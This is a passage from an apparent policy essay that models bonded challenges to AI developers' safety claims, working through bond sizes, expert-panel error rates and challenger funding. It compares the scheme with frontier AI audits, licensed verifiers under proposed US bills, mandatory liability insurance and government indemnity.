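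Large bonds are hard on honest developers when judges make mistakes. If a single judge is wrong 23% of the time, an honest developer would lose $333 million in 23% of the baseless challenges that reach a ruling. That is an average loss of $77 million per ruling, which no sensible developer would accept.

Requiring more votes helps, even though it lets more guilty developers escape and so calls for a larger bond:

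| Who must rule against the developer | Punished if the claim is false | Punished if the claim is true | Bond needed | Honest developer's average loss per baseless challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 77% | 23% | $333 million | $77 million |
| Two of three | 87% | 13% | $297 million | $40 million |
| All three | 46% | 1% | $562 million | $7 million |

The second and third columns give the chances once a dispute reaches the panel. The bond in each row is calculated on the assumption that challengers bring a case against 39% of false claims.

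The scheme can require different numbers of votes for the reward and the punishment. If two of the three experts side with the challenger, the challenger receives $100,000 from the bond, but the panel destroys the rest only if all three do. An honest challenger keeps the good odds of a majority vote, while an honest developer is much less likely to lose the whole bond.

The figures for two or three experts hold only if the experts make mistakes independently. If all three had learned the same mistaken view, they would make the same mistake. In the worst case, unanimity would offer no protection, and the average loss on a $562 million bond would be $129 million. The panel should therefore include people with different backgrounds, such as a professional penetration tester and an academic who studies how to test AI models.

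Locking up $562 million for seven months would cost about $16 million if the developer could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A guarantee from a bank or an insurer might be cheaper, and the guarantor would have its own reason to check the claim. Whoever sets the terms should estimate what a false claim would be worth to the developer, using evidence such as the developer's sales forecasts, because developers have a motive to give a low figure.

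### Poor challengers and rich developers

Even with an average gain of $63,000, a challenger who is right has about a 13% chance of losing $45,000, the bond plus the cost of the run. A graduate student couldn't afford that risk but a rival AI company easily could, so without outside funding, most challenges might come from competitors. They have little reason to expose a fault that their own models share.

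Backers could take on the risk in return for part of the reward. Suppose a fund pays for the run and the bond and takes half of the reward. A researcher who is right would earn about $43,000 on average and could lose only time. The fund would make about $20,000 on average if the researcher was right and lose about $35,000 if the researcher was wrong. It would break even only if about 64% of the people it backed were right, so it would need its own experts to choose among them.

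Making runs free for everyone would be simpler, but it would remove part of the deterrent against dishonest challenges. With a single judge who errs 23% of the time, a dishonest challenger who paid nothing for the run would gain $3,750 on average. With a three-expert panel, the same challenger would lose about $8,000 on average, if the experts don't make the same mistakes.

A rich developer can also hire better lawyers and expert witnesses, and offer jobs to the people most likely to challenge it. The terms can reduce the first advantage by giving both sides the same page limit and a fixed deadline, but they can't do much about job offers.

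The right bond size also depends on the developer. A small company would probably gain less than $100 million from a false claim, so a smaller bond could deter it. A fixed bond of $562 million would keep small companies out of the scheme, while the largest could easily afford it.

### The incentive to claim less

A developer can protect its bond by claiming less. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that outsiders could push the model's true average above 20%, but only a 1% chance that they could push it above 30%. Under the bond, a false claim costs the developer about $100 million on average, so claiming a 20% ceiling has an expected cost of about $10 million, and claiming a 30% ceiling about $1 million. If nothing else depends on the ceiling, the developer will choose 30% over 20%, and it might prefer to make no claim at all.

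The developer's obligations therefore have to depend on the claim. In this example, the safety policy requires extra safeguards for a model above 20%. If the developer can avoid those safeguards only by posting a bond on the 20% ceiling, it gains nothing by making a vaguer claim. However, developers write their own safety policies, even under California's SB 53, so they could raise the limit instead. The scheme works best if a regulator or an industry body sets one limit for all developers.

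Even then, developers may concentrate on the test and neglect other dangers. Weil (2026) makes a similar objection in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* to laws that protect certified developers from lawsuits. Such protection replaces a general incentive to reduce risk with an incentive to do whatever earns the certificate.

### Auditors, licensed verifiers and insurers

Bonded challenges have several rivals, most of which have far more political support. They differ mainly in who pays for the checking, who chooses the checker and who loses money if the checker misses something:

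| Approach | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who bears the loss from a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded challenge | Challengers and their backers, with a reward from the developer's bond if they win | Nobody, since anyone can volunteer | The public |
| Frontier AI auditing | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The public, though the auditor's reputation suffers |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The public, though the verifier may lose its licence |
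| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then the public |
| Government indemnity | The developer, through fees | The government, which surveys experts | The government |

Auditors can examine evidence that challengers never see. Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on deep, secure access to private information about a company's models, its internal use of them, its security and its decision-making. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, whereas a bonded claim covers one fixed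 version of a model.

The weak point is the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also say there is an urgent need to study ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

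Developers may soon have auditors anyway. On 3 December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Stan also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The underlying accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

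Licensing would make outside checks compulsory. According to BillTrack50, the original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill, would have required the largest developers to be assessed continually by licensed "independent verification organizations". PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, welcomed the bill as a step towards a competitive marketplace of verifiers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory audits.

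That version went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which is one of three serious proposals before Congress. None had become law by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.
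- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Connecticut has gone further than Congress. Weil reports that an AI law the state passed in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. SB 813, a California bill that offered stronger protection, failed.

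Weil's main objection to these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. The government could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences, but it would need expertise to recognise leniency, and it would be using private verifiers because it lacks that expertise.

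A bonded challenge avoids this problem because the developer doesn't choose its challengers. Governments could also do the checking themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. But a rule that depends on government testing is weak if the agency is understaffed.

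Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays for mistakes. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who stood to lose money when electrical faults burned down buildings. An AI insurer could charge more for models that are hard to evaluate and cover developers only if they fix faults. It would monitor a developer for as long as the policy ran.

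A developer loses its bond when a claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas an insurer pays when the developer is liable for harm, even if every published claim was true. If the model in the example could solve 35% of the hacking tasks but no criminal had yet used it, a challenger could win while the insurer would owe nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also needs strong liability law, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes has little to insure.

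The largest risks are too big for either approach. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while society's is $100 million, so the premium would reflect only a hundredth of the danger. Weil accepts that premiums will reveal little about extreme risks. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for risks that premiums don't cover. Catastrophe bonds could cover some large losses with money that investors put up in advance, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require developers to have this coverage to get a licence.

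In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. If 30% of experts chose an answer that the group had expected only 20% to choose, those experts would earn a bonus. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for each expert who expects most others to be honest.

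Developers would still want to report low risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research. The survey would let developers share what their private evidence implies about risk without revealing the evidence, which a bonded challenge can't easily do. But the survey measures what experts believe, and they may all be wrong. Trout also acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe any more than a company could.

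These approaches can be combined by having a licensed verifier post a bond on each certificate, which would give it something to lose if it was too lenient. Suppose a verifier would lose $10 million in future fees by failing a developer, and outsiders could expose and punish 30% of false certificates. A bond of just over $33 million would make leniency unprofitable. The developer would have to post ten times as much at the same rate of punishment, because it stands to gain $100 million. This depends on the developer not secretly sharing that gain with the verifier, so it would be safer for someone other than the developer to choose the verifier.
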